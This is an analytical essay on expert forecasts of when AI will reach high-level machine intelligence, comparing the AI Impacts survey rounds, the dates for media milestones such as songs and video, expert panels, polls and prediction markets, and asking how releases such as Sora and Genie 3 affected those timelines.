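AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round of its survey, came out in September 2026, but the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the researchers answered in December 2024. About 10% of those invited replied. The survey team thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team samples from. People at those companies are also the most likely to have seen unreleased video models.

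In the 2023 round, each person answered questions about four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Even if a forecast of 2028 for a hit song is correct, the song might therefore appear several months later, or never if no laboratory tries to make it.

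The gamma curve that the team fitted to each person's three answers has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. The team chose the curve with the smallest total squared error. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i*'s curve gives to arrival by year *t*, the combined forecast of *N* people is

*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

Averaging probabilities is much safer than averaging dates. Some respondents wrote that a milestone would never happen, which the team recorded as 100 million years. If one person in ten gave that answer, the average date would be at least ten million years away, while the average probability would just never rise above 90%.

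Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgements. The wording of the question matters even more. In 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the survey analysis weights them equally.

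This difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But wording probably did not cause that change, because every round used both versions. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Media milestones compared with HLMI

The 2023 survey included several creative tasks. Grace and colleagues report at least a 50% chance that, by 2028, AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gives dates before 2030 for a Top 40 pop song and a New York Times bestseller. Another task was to watch a short video of a scene and produce a realistic video of it from a new angle. This was not among the six tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years, so its forecast date was 2033 at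 the latest.

| Task in the 2023 survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years before HLMI (2047) |
|---|---|---|
| Song like a popular musician's | 2028 or earlier | At least 19 |
| Top 40 pop song | Before 2030 | More than 17 |
| Bestselling book | Before 2030 | More than 17 |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 2033 or earlier | At least 14 |
| Equations governing a virtual world, after spending time in it | 2035 | 12 |
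| High-quality machine-learning paper, researched and written | 2042 | 5 |
| Theorem publishable in a top mathematics journal | 2045 | 2 |
| Long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | 3 years after |

The virtual-world task is the closest of these to what DeepMind and LeCun hope world models will do. The AI has to work out the laws of an unfamiliar world and write them down, but does not have to produce a picture. Researchers expected this to take at least two years longer than generating a video of a scene from a new angle, which fits the evidence that a generator can get a scene's appearance right before it gets the physics right.

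Forecasts of when AI will write a bestselling book changed the most. In 2016 the researchers expected this in 2049, only 12 years before HLMI. By 2023 that forecast had moved at least 19 years earlier, and the one for HLMI 14 years earlier. Writing a bestseller had once seemed to need AI fairly close to human level, but it had become one of the nearer milestones.

Researchers expect AI to reach media milestones well before HLMI, which also limits how much reaching one should change their HLMI forecasts. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and is 98% sure that AI will have matched a popular musician by then. If AI does so tomorrow, she can rule out the 2% chance that it would fail, and her forecast for HLMI rises to 0.50/0.98, or 51%. She would need another reason to raise it further, such as surprise at how early it happened.

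### Whether milestones drive the HLMI date

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. If researchers forecast HLMI by estimating when AI could do the last of these tasks, we would expect the two changes to be more similar. They seem to have revised their general view of AI much more than their views of particular tasks.

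The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because a task expected in six years cannot move 13 years earlier. Comparing proportions is fairer. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by about 35%. If the wait for a task expected in 2028 had also fallen by 35%, from 6 years to 3.9, its new date would have been late 2026, about 1.1 years earlier. The one-year average is therefore about what proportional shortening would produce for tasks expected that soon.

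Still, of the 32 dates, 21 became earlier and 11 became later. A uniform rise in optimism would not have made a third of them later, so either researchers had separate reasons for some of the changes or the forecasts are noisy. Noise is a reasonable guess, because each task had a few hundred answers and opinions varied very widely.

Forecasters outside the survey also seem to treat near milestones and general AI as separate questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 results about equally well; those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and be decades apart on general AI, because large improvements on benchmarks may or may not bring broader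 effects on society. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

This makes it hard to use media milestones to judge who is right about when HLMI will arrive. If people with short and long timelines expected much the same video generators in 2025, the arrival of those generators does not favor either timeline.

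### Inconsistent dates

HLMI includes every task that people do for work, so no such task should have a later date than HLMI. If this holds for each person's curve, it also holds for the combined forecast, which is the average of the curves. AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so the people who answered about songs should have roughly the same views on HLMI as everyone else.

The media milestones pass this test easily and the publishable theorem passes by two years, but the Millennium Prize problem fails by three. Taken at face value, the last result is incoherent. Mathematicians work on such problems, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply would have to be better at solving them.

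The three-year difference is not a serious contradiction on its own. HLMI only has to outperform human workers, who might need another fifty years to solve a given problem. A machine could be better than any mathematician and still need five years to solve it. The difference might also be due to chance, since about 250 people answered the question on unsolved problems and 1,714 answered the one on HLMI.

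In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 round "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". The worst contradiction is between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor, which should be nearly the same. Full automation was forecast for 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 round and 56 years after it in the 2024 round.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

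Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for this gap. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents who expected a war or a collapse might have given full automation a later date.

Disruption is unlikely to be the main reason researchers expected full automation so much later than HLMI. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 30% by 2037. It gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2037. To account for that gap, disruption would have to prevent full automation by 2037 in two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have happened. Few researchers can have expected that much disruption within 14 years.

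If "occupations" made people think of physical work, that may explain part of the gap, but it can hardly explain a similar gap in the 2016 results for AI research, which involves very little physical work. Grace and colleagues asked when the job of AI researcher could be automated. Respondents who had studied in Asia put this 109 years away but HLMI only 30 years away. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 124 and 74 years.

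Before giving a date for full automation, respondents also considered several jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although they were asked to consider only whether machines could do the work.

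Thirty-nine answers placed arts, entertainment, sports and media occupations among the last to be automated, which is not strong evidence that creative work will resist automation longest. Computer and mathematical occupations received 91 answers, and the 39 make up one in eight of the 312 answers in the five largest categories. The arts and media category also includes athletes, whose audiences presumably want to watch people.

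Those 39 answers also don't clearly conflict with the early date for a song. A song is one product, and a musician also has to decide what is worth recording, perform it, and keep an audience interested for years. If AI Impacts had asked about the occupation of musician, it would probably have received a later date than 2028, as it did for AI research. The early dates for songs and videos are therefore not forecasts that musicians and film-makers will soon be replaceable.

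### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same experts. The panel also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Some of its results use a measured scale, which avoids many of the problems with words like "task" and "occupation".

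In the spring of 2026, for instance, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

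The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, not in 2030. The experts may have had good reasons to expect slower progress, but they may also have thought less carefully about the end of the decade than about December. A similar tendency could explain why the AI Impacts respondents' dates for near-term milestones are so hard to reconcile with their dates for HLMI.

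The experts also disagree widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a 2025 question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%. The review adds that experts have no track record on general AI itself, so nobody can check which of them are well calibrated.

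Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, a finding discussed under *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, and later corrected the wording.

The share of panellists an expert expects to choose the rapid scenario can be very different from the probability that most of them will choose it. An expert who is certain that 23 in every 100 will choose it would answer 23%, and sees no chance that most will. An expert who sees a 23% chance that all of them will choose it, and a 77% chance that none will, would also answer 23%, but gives rapid progress a real chance. The same problem affects any forecast that someone has to settle by judgement, such as whether a film is good.

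### A poll from October 2026

A recent poll gives much earlier dates than AI Impacts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers at the start of October 2026. The poll defined general AI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that general AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought it had arrived or expected it by 2031.

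Much of the difference from the HLMI date of 2042 probably comes from the definition. Cybernews did not require physical work or lower costs, and it specified "a wide range" of tasks rather than every task. Nearly two years also passed between the AI Impacts survey and this one. With 103 respondents, the 22.3% has a margin of about eight percentage points either way from sampling error alone, and the people who answered may not be typical of the field.

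Of the respondents, 52.4% said that general AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it had arrived or would do so within five years. At least 18% must therefore have held both views, presumably because they expect the breakthrough soon. Such people could regard steady improvement in video as irrelevant to their short timelines.

### What the film market adds

In April 2026, traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave AI a 26% chance of being able to make a film roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production by early 2028. Because HLMI includes the ability to make films, anyone who accepts that estimate can give HLMI at most a 26% chance by the same date. The researchers' 2023 forecast of 10% by 2027 is well below that.

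General AI as Metaculus defines it does not have to make films, so the limit does not apply directly. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave such a system a 25% chance of arriving before the end of November 2027. Suppose that, if it does arrive, the film has a 50% chance of existing by early 2028. That accounts for 12.5 of the 26 percentage points the market gives the film. The other 13.5 must come from the 75% of cases without general AI, in which the film would have an 18% chance. Neither the 50% nor the 18% seems absurd, so both forecasts can be right.

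The market price also depends on how traders expect the market to be settled. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will make a film most viewers would enjoy, and a 65% chance that, if it does, the person who settles the market will accept the film as comparable to a studio production. If she assumes no other film would be accepted, she should value "yes" at 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%. Someone who doubts the film will be good but expects a lenient judge could arrive at the same price. A change in the price may therefore reflect an argument about the rules rather than a new video model.

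Past forecasts about generated media don't clearly show that forecasters consistently expect progress too early or too late. The Metaculus community gave a 90% chance that an image model would win Scott Alexander's bet on composition in 2023, but none did. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would be wrong on one in ten such questions, so this miss alone doesn't prove bad judgement. Researchers in 2016, by contrast, expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and language models were doing it competently by the end of 2022.

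### Forecasts after DALL-E 2, Sora and Genie 3

The releases of DALL-E 2, Sora and Genie 3 are notable tests of whether better media generation shortens timelines for general AI. AI Impacts surveyed researchers before and after the first two, but has published no survey taken since Genie 3.

| Release | Major general-purpose models released nearby | HLMI date before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, 6 April 2022 | PaLM, 4 April; Gato, 12 May | 2061 (2016), then 2060 (2022) |
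| Sora, 15 February 2024 | Gemini 1.5, the same day | 2047 (October 2023), then 2042 (December 2024) |
| Genie 3, 5 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August | No later survey |

DALL-E 2 had little visible effect on the researchers' forecasts. They could already have seen it when they answered in the summer of 2022, but their HLMI date was only one year earlier than in 2016. Because the surveys were six years apart, DALL-E 2 could still have shortened timelines that had lengthened in the years before its release.

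A nearly constant date can also conceal growing optimism. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. Until it arrives, her median is always about 6.6 years away, so her predicted date gets a year later with every year that passes. If the date stays the same instead, she must have seen something encouraging. By that standard, the researchers became more optimistic between 2016 and 2022, since their forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 37. But large language models also developed over those years, from the first GPT to PaLM, so the added optimism may not have come from progress in generated images and video.

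The 13-year drop came next, in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues describe the year before it as one of broad progress, and their examples are ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard, Bing's chatbot and two versions of Claude. Image generators also improved a great deal that year, and respondents did not have to say what had changed their minds. Language models are still the more plausible cause, because the largest change followed the arrival of good chatbots rather than good image generators.

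The five-year drop between October 2023 and December 2024 might be partly due to Sora. Gemini 1.5, which could take in far more text, audio and video at once than earlier models, or o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, could equally have contributed. Because the surveys were 14 months apart, their results can't separate the effects of these models.

Metaculus forecasters can change their answers on any day, but in these three cases the timing of a change hardly helps to identify its cause, because other major AI models came out around the same time. PaLM, a large Google language model, preceded DALL-E 2 by two days. Gato followed DALL-E 2 by five weeks. It was a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm, so it was more obviously relevant to generality than an image generator was. Sora and Gemini 1.5 were announced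 on the same day, so even if a forecast fell sharply that week, the timing would not show which release people had reacted to.

Metaculus's question about weakly general AI does not require a system to generate media, so if Genie 3 brought that date forward, it must have done so mainly as evidence of progress in other areas. The harder Metaculus question includes building a model car with a robot, and practice in generated worlds could help with that directly. A forecaster persuaded by DeepMind's argument about practice should therefore have moved the harder date more, which would have narrowed the gap between the two dates. In October 2025, two months after Genie 3, the gap was still more than five years.

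The same reasoning applies to any change in the forecast date for weakly general AI during 2025 and 2026. Media generation is one of many possible causes, along with GPT-5 and its successors and the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. The date may also move later for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, because a single system has to pass all four tests and no one is required to run them.

Conditional forecasts would avoid much of this guesswork. Before a release, a platform could ask users how likely general AI is by 2032 if some generator keeps a world consistent for an hour by the end of 2027, and how likely it is if none does. Suppose a forecaster answers 40% and 30%, and thinks there is a 50% chance that such a generator arrives by then. Her overall forecast is 35%, and the generator's arrival would raise it to 40%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.24.

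If she were instead 90% sure that the generator would arrive, her overall forecast would already be 39%, and its arrival would raise that by only one percentage point. A release can therefore be important for general AI and still barely change forecasts when it happens, because people who follow the field already expected it.
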